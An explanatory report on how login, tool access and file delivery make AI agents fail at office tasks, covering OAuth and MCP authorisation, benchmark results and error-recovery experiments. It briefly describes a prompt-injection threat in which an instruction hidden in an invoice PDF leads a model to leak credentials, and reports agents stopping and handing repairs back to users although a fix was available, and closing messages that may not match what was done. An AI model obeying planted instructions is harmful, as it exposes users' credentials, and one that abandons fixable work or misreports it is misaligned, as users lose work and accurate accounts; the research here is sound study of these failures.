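# Login, tool access and file delivery as causes of failure when AI agents do office work

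## What an office workflow requires of an agent

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result until it stops. Companies use agents for office work such as answering email, updating customer records and preparing spreadsheets. A single task often involves several online services, each with its own accounts and permissions, so problems with login, tool access or file delivery can make an agent fail even when its reasoning is sound. The agent may never get permission to open a service. It may call the wrong function, or call the right one in the wrong format. It may also do the job correctly but leave the finished file where nobody else can open it.

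A routine finance task can involve login, tool access and file delivery. Suppose October's supplier invoices are stored as PDFs on a shared drive. A manager asks an agent to check the invoices against the company's accounting service, save a spreadsheet that marks whether each one matches, and send it to the colleague who approves payments.

### From model to end state

The language model only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, opens drives and sends emails for it. The harness also supplies the instructions, the list of available tools, the files and the rules for stopping. When the model needs the October invoices, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs (here, a drive search with a folder name and a date range). The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes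 another call or a closing message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an agent's score always measures the model and the harness together. The same model can do much better or worse in a different harness, and some of the evidence on office work depends on that difference.

Each service also needs a way to offer its functions to the harness. A common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a service puts its tools behind a program, the MCP server, that any agent can connect to. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, in which the application that runs the agent acts as host. The host opens one client for each server, controls which connections to permit, and enforces the rules on user consent. Servers cannot read the whole conversation or see into each other,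 so the drive's server cannot pass an invoice total directly to the accounting server, and the total has to go through the host. In the simplest arrangement, the model reads the total in one tool result and writes it into the next call. If the model misreads a digit, the accounting service will work correctly but with the wrong amount.

The agent can build the spreadsheet in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can run code and edit files without touching the company's own machines. Anthropic at first ran its hosted agents with the harness, the sandbox and the login credentials all in one container. A malicious instruction in an invoice PDF could therefore give an attacker the credentials just by getting the model to read its own surroundings. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a redesign in which the credentials for MCP tools sit in a vault outside the sandbox.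 A separate proxy fetches them and calls the outside service, and the harness never handles them. Because the sandbox is isolated, a spreadsheet saved there reaches the shared drive only when a further call copies it out.

When the agent stops, it usually writes a closing message, for example to report that it has sent the reconciled spreadsheet. The end state is what exists at that moment, such as the file in the drive, the email in the colleague's inbox and the records in the accounting service. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, when only the airline's database can show whether there is a reservation. A grader (the program, model or person that scores a run) can check the message or the end state, and the message may not match the end state.

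### Twelve steps and where they break

One reasonable way to divide the invoice task gives twelve steps.

| Step | What the agent has to do | Where it is most likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign in to the shared drive | Login |
| 2 | Find the folder with October's invoices | Tool access |
| 3 | Open every PDF | Tool access |
| 4 | Pick out supplier, invoice number and amount | The work itself |
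| 5 | Sign in to the accounting service | Login |
| 6 | Look up the record for each invoice | Tool access |
| 7 | Compare amounts and dates | The work itself |
| 8 | Decide how to mark duplicates and part payments | The work itself |
| 9 | Write the spreadsheet in the sandbox | File delivery |
| 10 | Reopen it and check that every row is there | File delivery |
| 11 | Upload it to the right folder | File delivery |
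| 12 | Email it to the colleague | File delivery |

The division is rough. For example, step 12 needs its own login, and choosing the wrong tool can spoil any step that uses a tool.

Login involves two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. After a login, the service typically issues an access token, a temporary credential that it checks on every later call. The token carries scopes, which are named sets of permissions. At step 5, the agent may hold a valid token whose scopes cover payments but not invoices, or one that expires halfway through the lookups. A person would sign in again, perhaps with a code from a phone, but the agent may not have a phone.

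Once an agent has logged in, it can still fail by choosing the wrong tool or calling the right one incorrectly. The accounting service may offer one tool that searches bills and another that searches bill payments. Both return a list of suppliers and amounts, but only one returns the list needed for step 6. Even with the right tool, a date in the wrong format can produce an error, or an empty result that looks as if no records match.

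File delivery means handing over the deliverable, which is the file or record that the task requires. The spreadsheet has to exist, open, contain the right rows and reach the colleague. A person doing steps 9 to 12 would see at once if an attachment were missing, but an agent sees this only if it makes a call to check.

### How small errors add up

If each of the twelve steps succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹². An agent with *p* = 0.95 would then finish the invoices correctly about 54% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.99 about 89% of the time. To reach 90%, an agent would need *p* to be about 0.991.

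Twelve steps is also a modest number. The reference solutions in *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking workflows, take a median of 33 tool calls and range from 22 to 67. At 33 steps, a 95% success rate per step gives an 18% success rate for the whole task, and 99% per step gives 72%.

The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. If *s* is the success rate wanted for the whole task and *p* is the success rate per step, that task has *H* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a success rate of one half, that is about 13 steps at 95% per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws the optimistic conclusion that once step accuracy is high, a gain that looks trivial on a short test makes much longer tasks feasible.

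The risk of failure compounds in the same way when a task is repeated. New invoices arrive every month, and the finance department cares whether the agent gets them right every time. Testers therefore report both pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that passes 75% of single attempts passes three in a row 42% of the time.

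This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently, and there is good reason to doubt that in office work. If the agent lacks a permission in the accounting service, for example, all of its lookups there fail together. Failures that cluster in the same runs spoil fewer runs than the same number spread evenly, which pushes the real success rate above the formula's estimate. Recovery, when the agent notices an error and tries again, has the same effect. But dependence can also lower the success rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, and cites repeated runs of an agent test, Toolathlon, in which one call off the standard path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would stray too.

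Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *APIFlow-Bench*. They work at Postman, a company that makes software for testing the interfaces between programs. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks on mock services, which imitate real ones and make a test safe to repeat, and also gave the models each subtask on its own. Multiplying the separate success rates predicted that the models would pass 41.4% of attempts at the 20-subtask chains. They actually passed 74.4%, excluding two of the eleven chains, which no model passed.

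Part of the gap comes from the grading. For a long chain, the grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones on which something later depended. The median successful run made 14 tool calls for its 20 subtasks, so the models could evidently skip some of the work that the prediction counted. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to correlated competence, meaning that a model that copes with the early part of a service tends to cope with the later part. The experiment therefore rules out simple multiplication for this kind of task, but it does not give a better formula. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reaches a similar position on the wider literature. It describes a split between runs that go fine and runs that derail completely, rather than a steady decay, and warns that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the derailment.

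### An early test across several applications

In 2024 researchers began to measure this kind of work across several office applications. *OFFICEBENCH* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of PDF invoices, where someone must extract the data, enter it into financial software, flag discrepancies and write payment reminders. Its 300 tasks run in a container with Word, Excel, PDF, calendar, email and a few other applications. The agent works in one application at a time and switches when it needs another. When it stops, the researchers save the whole file system and check it against a reference answer or with a short piece of code. If the task is to schedule a meeting when two people are both free, the code checks that the event is in both calendars and doesn't clash with anything else.

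The best model, GPT-4 Omni, passed 47% of the tasks, against 93% for two computer science graduate students. It passed 64.5% of tasks that needed one application, 60% of those that needed two, and 21.4% of those that needed three. If the model had an independent 64.5% chance of success with each application, it would have passed about 42% of the two-application tasks and 27% of the three-application ones. It did better than that with two applications and worse with three.

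Wang and colleagues describe three typical failures. Some agents repeated an operation that had already worked, and the harness ended the run after five repeats. Some called operations that did not exist in the current application. Others planned badly across applications, for example by trying to edit a PDF directly when the available tools required a conversion to Word and back.

The scores don't establish how far these failures were the model's fault. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a held-out part of OfficeBench, after 14 tasks were dropped as infeasible. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B solved 17.2% of the held-out tasks when its prompt documented only the tools for the task, and 89.1% when the prompt also contained advice and worked examples for that kind of task. The advice came from people who had watched agents fail on similar tasks, so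 some of the gain is from coaching for the test. But the model was the same in both conditions, and it had lacked instruction in how to do the job with those tools.

Agents have since improved a great deal. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that the best score on WorkBench, a similar office test from 2024, had risen from 43% to 98% by June 2026. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports that the top agents score 98% on 52 Excel, Word and PowerPoint tasks that they see only as screenshots. Styles and Miller treat the rise on WorkBench as an upper bound on the real improvement. Correcting faulty tasks alone raised GPT-4's score by eight points, and newer models may have seen the answers, which have been public since 2024. Styles and Miller also replaced the 2024 harness, which had to extract each tool call from free text.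 Badly formatted calls had been the most common failure, and they disappeared with an interface that forces every call into a fixed structure.

### Access, delivery or wrong work

OfficeBench could not measure login because each of its mailboxes is a folder of files and each calendar is a single file, so agents have no account to sign in to and no token that can expire. Real office work has accounts and tokens, and the benchmark leaves open how many of the failures there come from access and delivery and how many from mistakes in the work itself.

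Nine of the twelve steps in the invoice task fall under login, tools or files, but that doesn't mean those steps cause most of the failures. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of enterprise email and productivity tasks, one GPT-5.4 configuration passed only 28.2% of the scenarios, even though 96.8% of its tool calls succeeded. The best model in the test passed 33.5%.

In 77% of the failing runs on the long chains of Wan and colleagues, the records were in the correct state and only the final answer failed. These were not necessarily delivery failures, because an answer could fail for a wrong value as well as for a missing field. Nearly all of these cases also came from two of the synthetic worlds. How many failures count as delivery failures depends on the definition. In the narrow sense, a delivery failure is a run in which at least one required file is missing or empty. A run that delivers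 a spreadsheet with the wrong total therefore fails, but not because of delivery.

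## How agents log in to office services, and where login stops them

The invoice agent needs permission from the shared drive, the accounting service and the email system. It can get that permission in four main ways, which differ in who has to act before the agent starts and in what can cut off its access later.

### Keys, service accounts, sessions and delegated access

The simplest way for an agent to log in is with an API key, a long string that a service issues to an account holder and that a program attaches to every call. In an example from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, the user pastes a token for the code-hosting service GitHub into a configuration file. A desktop application reads the file and starts a GitHub MCP server on the user's machine, and that server sends the token to GitHub. After this one-time setup, the agent can work unattended until the key expires or someone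 revokes it.

A key doesn't show which program is using it, so several agents often share one. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right. The figures are second-hand, so they are better evidence that key sharing is common than of its exact extent. If an administrator revokes a shared key because one agent misbehaved, all the other agents using it stop too.

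A service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. An administrator creates it, sets its permissions and gives the program a secret to sign in with. An agent using a service account doesn't have to get past a login page, but it doesn't inherit any employee's permissions. If the finance team has shared its October invoices folder only with its own members, the agent can't see the invoices until someone shares the folder with the service account.

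An agent can also use the same website that people use. It opens a browser and types in a user name and password, or takes over a browser in which the user has already signed in. This works even for services that offer no interface for programs. But the agent faces the same checks as human visitors, such as a code sent to a phone, a link in an email, or a page that tests for automated traffic.

With delegated access, the user doesn't have to give the agent a password. Under OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, the user signs in to the service and allows a particular program to do particular things on their behalf. The service then gives the program an access token with scopes that match those permissions.

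### The OAuth flow, step by step

Most agents that act for a person use OAuth's authorisation code flow. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the version for the protocol (MCP). In the invoice example, the client needs to read bills from the accounting service. The client is the part of the agent's application that connects to one MCP server. An authorisation server, which may belong to the accounting service or another company, handles the login and issues the tokens.

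| Step | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The client obtains an ID that the authorisation server accepts | Sometimes a developer or administrator who registers the client by hand |
| Request | The client calls the MCP server without a token, and the server's refusal points to the authorisation server | Software only |
| Consent | The client opens a login page, where the user signs in and approves the scopes | A person and a browser; an administrator too, if the company restricts which programs staff may approve |
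| Code | The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a code | The same browser |
| Token | The client exchanges the code for an access token and perhaps a refresh token | Software only |
| Call | The client attaches the access token to every request | Software only |
| Refresh | The client uses the refresh token to get a new access token | Software only, if the client has a refresh token; otherwise the person again |

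The code keeps the access token out of the browser, where another program might read it. Before opening the login page, the client generates a random secret *v* and sends only *c* = *h*(*v*) with the login request, where *h* is practically impossible to reverse. To redeem the code, the client has to send *v*, and the authorisation server checks that *h*(*v*) equals *c*, so a thief who has only the code can't redeem it. Because redeeming the code requires *v*, the login has to start from the client, and a manager can't approve the accounting service in advance and leave a code ready for the agent.

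Consent is the one step that always needs a person. If the manager approves all three services while setting up the task, the agent can work alone until its tokens expire. Under Model Context Protocol, a client can request refresh tokens but should not assume it will get any, because the authorisation server decides whether to issue them. Without a refresh token, the agent loses access when its first access token expires, and the manager has to log in again.

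### Unknown callers and forbidden calls

When a web service rejects a request, it returns a numbered status code. Code 401 means the service can't establish who is calling, because the request has no token or has one that is invalid or expired. Code 403 means the service accepts the caller's identity but doesn't allow the action. The official label for 401, "Unauthorized", is confusing because the problem is usually authentication.

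401 and 403 errors need different fixes. After a 401, the client can refresh its token or send the user through the login again. After a 403, logging in again as the same user with the same scopes produces the same error. A 403 can mean that the token lacks a scope the user could grant, or that the user has no right to the record. In the second case, the user's consent can't help, and the agent needs an administrator's help.

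MCP's procedure for handling a missing scope is called step-up authorisation. Suppose an agent's token only lets it read files on the shared drive, and it tries to upload a finished spreadsheet. The server should return a 403 that lists the scopes the upload needs. The client adds these to the scopes it requested before, because a token for writing alone might no longer let it read files. It then sends the user back to the consent page and retries the upload. MCP also advises servers to list every missing scope at once, so that the user doesn't have to consent several times. A client that acts on its own behalf, as with a service account, may stop without requesting more scopes.

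MCP clients should also start with only the scopes they need, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. However, missing permissions then show up in the middle of a task. The invoice agent could read every PDF, compare the amounts and build the spreadsheet before it got its first 403 error at step 11, the upload, by which time the manager may have gone home.

An access token can expire at any step and interrupt the task. MCP requires a server to answer an expired token with a 401, the same code a client gets on its first call, before anyone has logged in. A client with a refresh token can usually get a new access token without the user noticing.

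### What MCP requires

Authorisation in MCP is optional. The July 2026 specification recommends its OAuth rules for servers that clients reach over the web. A server on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, as the GitHub server does.

A web server that adopts the rules has to publish the location of its authorisation server, and the client has to name the MCP server it wants a token for. The MCP server must then check that each token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. This stops a malicious server from reusing a token elsewhere. It also means the drive's token won't work at the accounting service, so the manager may have to consent separately to each service.

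These rules have changed with every revision. The first version, from November 2024, had no mandatory authentication. The revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The 18 June revision made MCP servers "resource servers", which check tokens but leave the login to an authorisation server, and required clients to name the server for which they want a token (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The 25 November revision added a way to request further scopes in the middle of a task (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). It also recommended a new form of registration, in which the client uses a web address as its ID and the authorisation server reads a description of the client from that address.

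The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, is mostly about which authorisation server a client is dealing with. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must check the issuer's name, if the authorisation server's response includes one, before redeeming an authorisation code, and must register again when a service changes its authorisation server. If the accounting service moved its login to a new provider, an agent that kept its old registration would fail, even though the user's account was unchanged. The revision also deprecates dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself with a single automated request. Deprecated features stay in the standard for at least twelve months.

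Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. An agent that connects to several services may therefore have to handle several versions of the login rules at once. MCP's release schedule should become easier to follow, since Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) have announced a move to two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*. But more changes to login are likely, because the same two maintainers made agent identity and security for companies a priority area in *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026).

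### Single sign-on

If every user must consent separately to every service, a company where 500 employees each connect ten services has 5,000 consent pages to complete. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, reports that the MCP community regards repeated consent prompts as one of the biggest difficulties in managing company connections. The post also announces that an MCP extension for this problem became stable on 18 June 2026, about a year after Parecki (2025) proposed it in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*.

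The extension gives the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that runs its single sign-on. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how it works:

1. The employee signs in to the agent's application through the identity provider, which gives the application a token that confirms who the employee is.
2. When the agent needs the accounting service, the application sends this token back to the identity provider and asks for a signed statement addressed to that service.
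3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, for example whether the employee belongs to the finance group, and issues the statement if the policy allows it.
4. The application presents the statement to the accounting service's authorisation server, which checks the signature and returns an ordinary access token.

The last exchange is a single request between programs that doesn't go through the browser, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The employee still has to sign in once but never sees a consent page for the accounting service. Instead, an administrator has to approve the service beforehand. If the policy excludes the employee, the application never receives a token, so the agent fails before it reaches the service, and the employee can't fix that by clicking "approve".

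The extension could also make token expiry less of a problem. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* argues that companies can use shorter-lived tokens without slowing anyone down, because the application can get new ones from the identity provider without asking the user.

Anthropic released its version as a beta that worked with only one identity provider, Okta, and seven services: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. None of these is an email, accounting or file-storage service, so the new flow wouldn't have helped the invoice agent.

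### How deployed MCP servers authenticate

Many MCP servers require no login. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found candidate servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices and contacted each one to confirm that it was live. Of the 7,973 live servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

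Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% of the 414 servers in a security audit lacked OAuth in July 2026, compared with about 70% in the larger survey. The samples aren't comparable, because Padilla drew on different sources and audited only 414 of 640 confirmed servers. Both studies also count servers rather than users, so a hobby project counts as much as a server that thousands of companies use, and neither study shows how often an office agent will meet a login.

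The survey by Zhou and colleagues also shows how hard it is for a newcomer to log in. Of 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised that clients could register themselves. On the others, which were more than half, someone might have to register the client by hand. The researchers set out to test the self-registration servers, and had 699 left after removing duplicates and servers that turned out to need no login. They could run the full login on only 119 of these, or 17%. Company access controls shut them out of 316, connections or runs failed on 207, and 50 did not offer the registration they advertised. They set aside another seven that approved the login without any user action. An agent without an invitation would also be shut out of the 316 restricted servers, though an employee of one of the companies behind them might get in easily.

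An agent may still lack access after it logs in. Of the 119 MCP servers, 81 were themselves OAuth clients of another service, such as a cloud platform. In these cases, the agent's client holds a token for the MCP server, and the MCP server needs its own authorisation from the other service. If either lapses, the agent's request fails.

### ClawBench: logging in on live websites

These surveys cover servers, not agents at work. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on agents that sign in through a browser. The researchers gave eight models 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job. Their software blocked the final request so that no order or application went through. An AI judge passed or failed each run by comparing it with that of a person who had already completed the same task in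 the same recording environment.

Every run started in a fresh browser, so the agent was never already signed in. It had a folder with an invented person's details, a working email account and a fake payment card, and its instructions allowed it to log in and create accounts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the most tasks (33.3%), followed by Qwen 3.5 (26.1%) and GLM-5 (24.2%). GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last with 3.3%. All eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks. They date from early 2026 or before, so newer models may well do better.

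To find out why the best model failed, the researchers read 26 of its failed runs and tagged each with one or more causes.

| Cause of failure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Runs |
|---|---|
| An anti-bot page blocked the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong product variant | 4 |
| The agent looped on a changing page | 3 |
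| The agent invented a value for a field | 2 |

The 26 runs have 29 tags in total, 13 of them for anti-bot or login problems. Because there are only three more tags than runs, at most three runs can have both problems. Access therefore played a part in 10 to 13 of the sampled failures, or 38% to 50%.

The sample covers only about a quarter of the model's 102 failures, too few to say much more than that. Even if the researchers had drawn it at random, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. The tags are also imprecise. One of the runs "stuck at login" was a grocery order in which the agent entered an email address and then stopped, so the fault could be the agent's as much as the site's.

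Phone codes and email checks rarely appear in this table, partly because of how the researchers chose and scored the tasks. They left out tasks with a mandatory phone code or identity check. If a site still asked for a phone number at sign-up, an agent passed if it had done everything up to that point, but an agent that couldn't get past an anti-bot page failed.

Verification does appear in a separate set of 40 tasks that the models failed. Some stopped at the last step, where the site required a one-time code, an email confirmation or billing details on file. Others, including tasks on Zillow, Indeed and Instacart, ended at an anti-bot page. In others, the agent ended up on a different website from the one in its instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't count how many of the 40 fall into each group.

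Among the weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite often reached the right site and then stopped acting at a navigation problem or an anti-bot page. Inactivity ended 131 of its 153 runs. Login can't explain much of GPT-5.4's low score, since it made at most four tool calls in half of its runs and ended 85 of the 153 itself.

Most of these sites serve consumers, and an office agent would often already have an account. Asana, a project management tool, was one of the sites with a verification step at the end. It was also one of the seven services that supported the company-managed login at launch, so an agent that failed at Asana's website could have gained access through its MCP server if the company used Okta and an administrator had approved the connection.

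## Recovering from expired logins, missing permissions and rate limits

An agent can lose access partway through a task even if every login worked at the start. In the invoice example, the accounting service might end the agent's session, refuse one kind of lookup, or enforce a rate limit, which is a cap on how many requests it accepts in a given time. The agent's software can fix some of these problems without involving the model, for instance by refreshing a token. When it can't, the model reads the service's error message and has to retry the call, fix the cause or stop.

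*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that the wording of that message can decide which of these happens. Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around web interfaces built for human programmers, and their messages suit a reader who can open a terminal, edit a settings file or come back in a minute. An agent in a chat application often has only the connected servers' tools. The server can't adapt its message to the caller, because this agent's requests look the same as those of a coding agent with a terminal.

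### Error messages in widely used servers

Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages, at most 30 per server, from the source code of 150 MCP servers. These were the most-starred servers on GitHub that use an official MCP toolkit and had an update in the past year. Nearly every message gives the cause of the failure, and 949 also give the caller a next step. About half of those steps (477) are right only under conditions that the server can't observe, such as the caller having a terminal.

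For credential errors, 62 of the 67 next steps require a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. One example is "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth". For rate limits, 20 of the 30 next steps amount to waiting and retrying, and don't name the call to repeat. One example is GitHub's "Wait before retrying."

AI agents labelled the messages from a written codebook, so individual counts could be off, though a result of 62 out of 67 would hold even with many labelling mistakes. The survey covers popular open-source servers, and those that accounting or email providers run for their own customers may have better messages.

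### One failed call, six messages

Xu and Wu tested how agents respond to such messages on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool use in which small programs simulate real services. They replayed a task's correct calls up to a chosen point, made the next call fail and saved the state of every service. They could then start an agent from the same point many times and change only the error message.

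The experiment used 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. In four types, the mistake is in the call itself: a value in the wrong format, a missing field, the wrong tool, or an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other three, the call is correct, but the login has expired, the session lacks a permission, or the service has reached its rate limit. Five OpenAI models ran each scenario three times with each of six messages, for a total of 15,120 trials. The models could make up to eight tool calls and had no terminal, browser or clock.

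In one scenario, the agent has to create a ticket. It logged in to the ticketing service earlier in the conversation, so it still has the login details. The session has since ended, and the call to create_ticket fails. Depending on the trial, the agent gets one of these messages:

- "Operation failed."
- The cause alone: "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists."
- The cause and "Please re-authorize to continue."
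- The cause and "Call ticket_login first."
- The cause and a wrong step, "Call close_ticket first."
- The cause and the Reddit command from the survey, which the agent has no terminal to run

To recover, the agent has to call the login tool with the earlier details and then repeat create_ticket. At the end of the turn, the grader compares the state of every service with the state that the reference calls produce. If the right user is logged in and the ticket exists, the agent has recovered. An agent that stops and explains that its login has expired fails the trial, even if the explanation is accurate, because it hasn't created the ticket.

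### Recovery rates

For the three failures that lie outside the agent's call, the average recovery rates of the five models were as follows.

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause alone | Cause and a step in developers' wording | Cause and a step that names a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired credentials | 61% | 82% | 45% (terminal command) | 84% (login tool) |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% ("Please re-authorize to continue.") | 53% (login tool) |
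| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% ("Wait before retrying.") | 88% (call to repeat) |

When credentials had expired, the terminal command cut recovery from 82% to 45%. Xu and Wu removed no tool or information when they added it, so the agents could still have logged in, as they usually did when they saw only the cause. With 24 scenarios per type the estimates are rough, but the 95% intervals for these two figures (70% to 92% and 35% to 54%) don't overlap. The difference between 82% and 84% is too small to mean anything, although the agents needed slightly fewer calls when the message named the login tool.

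GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the five models, fell from 75% to 6% (four recoveries in 72 trials). In 48 of the 68 failures, it ended by leaving the repair to the user, for example by asking them to sign in again, although the login tool was available to it. The drops were smaller for GPT-5.5 (18 points), GPT-6 Luna (26), GPT-5.6 Sol (35) and GPT-6 Sol (39).

Xu and Wu call this behaviour "literal compliance" and suggest that newer models give written instructions more weight. That fits OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, which describes Astra as more likely than earlier models to stop and ask the user, and as more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads. But five models from one company are weak evidence that the problem grows with capability, and much of the trend comes from Astra alone. The command was also for a Reddit server, which was unrelated to the task, and agents might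 react differently to a command for the right service.

When agents hit a rate limit, they recovered far more often after the message "Operation failed." than after one that gave the true cause. They recovered 66% of the time even when the message named the wrong tool, because they repeated the failed call anyway. Agents seem to try again when they get no explanation, but to treat a known limit as a reason to stop.

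### Why the wording matters only for some failures

For the four types of mistake in the agent's own call, the wording of the error message made almost no difference. Recovery under every message stayed within four points of recovery under "Operation failed." In one of these scenarios, an agent filling a car's fuel tank passes the amount as the text "40 gallons" where the tool expects a number. The agent can see the likely mistake in its call and correct it without help.

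If a session has expired, a correct call to create_ticket fails, and the same call works after a login. The agent can't find the fault by rereading the call and learns of it only from the error message. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) makes the general point that if two situations need different actions but look identical through a tool's interface, stronger reasoning can't guarantee that the agent picks the right one.

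### Rewriting the message or filtering it

The developer of an MCP server can replace the step with a call to one of the server's own tools, which every caller can make with or without a terminal. For a rate limit, the message becomes something like "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again". In the experiment, the repair added about one tool call per trial.

Developers of agents usually can't edit other people's servers, so Xu and Wu also tested a filter. Before the main model saw an error message, they had GPT-6 Luna delete every sentence with an instruction to the caller and keep the rest, using a short prompt. On expired credentials, this raised recovery after the terminal command from 45% to 82%. Where the deleted step had been correct, recovery fell by less than two percentage points. On real messages from the survey, the filter removed the step from 752 of 764 but kept the rest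 word for word in only 548. Running it on all 949 messages with a next step cost nine US cents.

Xu and Wu tested the filter only on expired credentials. Agents that saw only the cause of a rate limit recovered 5% of the time, so deleting a useful step there would probably make recovery much less likely. A harness therefore has to identify the type of error before it removes anything.

Choosing the right response to an error is hard if the harness has only the error's text. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, wrote rules that classify errors by their wording and then add one sentence of guidance. On ToolMaze, a public test with deliberately broken tools, the rules gave the right guidance for 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. With fixed error codes, the harness would not have to guess from the wording. *OpenPort Protocol*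 (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, gives each refusal a stable code and a recommended response. For an expired token, it recommends that the client stop and request a new one.

### Other models and harnesses

Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models and found that sensitivity to how an error is delivered isn't limited to OpenAI's models. After a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, five of the six models in their first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Adding a sentence saying that a retry should work helped in five of the six. So did moving the error from the tool result to a note among the user's messages.

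When the researchers put the note in the user's earlier message and deleted the failed call from the conversation, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors it couldn't fix. Even the instruction "Do not call any tool again." had no effect in 60 trials. When the note came in a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 trials. On ToolMaze, putting the note in a new message raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. A client that knew the exact type of each error did better still, by 17 to 19 points, which is another argument for error codes.

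Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found agents more robust. Six Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models worked on BFCL tasks in which one tool failed once. After a timeout, their end state matched that of a fault-free run about as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). The rate clearly fell only when a tool disappeared, to 39.9%. These results are compatible with Xu and Wu's, because the agents were told to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and a timeout message doesn't suggest giving up.

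The services in these BFCL experiments are small simulations, whereas agents in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) worked in an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform for managing code and related tasks. They had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and check the result, while Gupta's software injected errors such as a rate limit that lasted one or five seconds. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini fully completed 21 of 48 rate-limited runs, and 46 when the harness also retried a call once automatically. In later tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case that Gupta could observe, with or without written advice. These tests are weak evidence about harder tasks, because the harness already had automatic recovery and the prompt supplied the text of the issue and report. They suggest, however, that a current model with a good harness can get past a short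 rate limit.

Written advice sometimes made things worse. In Gupta's main experiment, GPT-4o mini completed 142 of 216 runs with a neutral reminder to continue and 124 with specific advice about the unfinished steps. In 20 cases the reminder worked and the advice didn't. All 20 involved rate limits, and each time the agent given the advice made no further tool call and reported the task as incomplete. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. Gupta can't show that this instruction caused the failures, but the agent behaved like one that reads "Wait before retrying." and stops. For the other two models in the experiment, the advice made little or no measurable difference.

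An agent with a terminal may have less trouble with temporary faults. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a coding agent recovered from a brief sandbox failure in all 102 runs, so automatic retries could not improve the recovery rate.

### What the experiment assumes

The 84% recovery on expired credentials depends on a login tool that the agent can call and a password it already has. Few servers in the survey offer such a tool. Of the 62 credential messages with steps meant for developers, only 12, from five servers, came from a server with a tool that could make the repair. A person has to step in when an API key expires or the client can't refresh an OAuth login, and Zhou and colleagues point out that keys and fixed tokens have no standard procedure for logging a user in. In those cases the agent can only save its work and name the service that needs reconnecting.

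The missing-permission scenarios are even less realistic, because logging in again restores the permission, which normally wouldn't happen with a real OAuth service. The rise from 0% to 53% is good evidence that agents act on what the message names, but it doesn't show much about whether they could fix a real permission problem.

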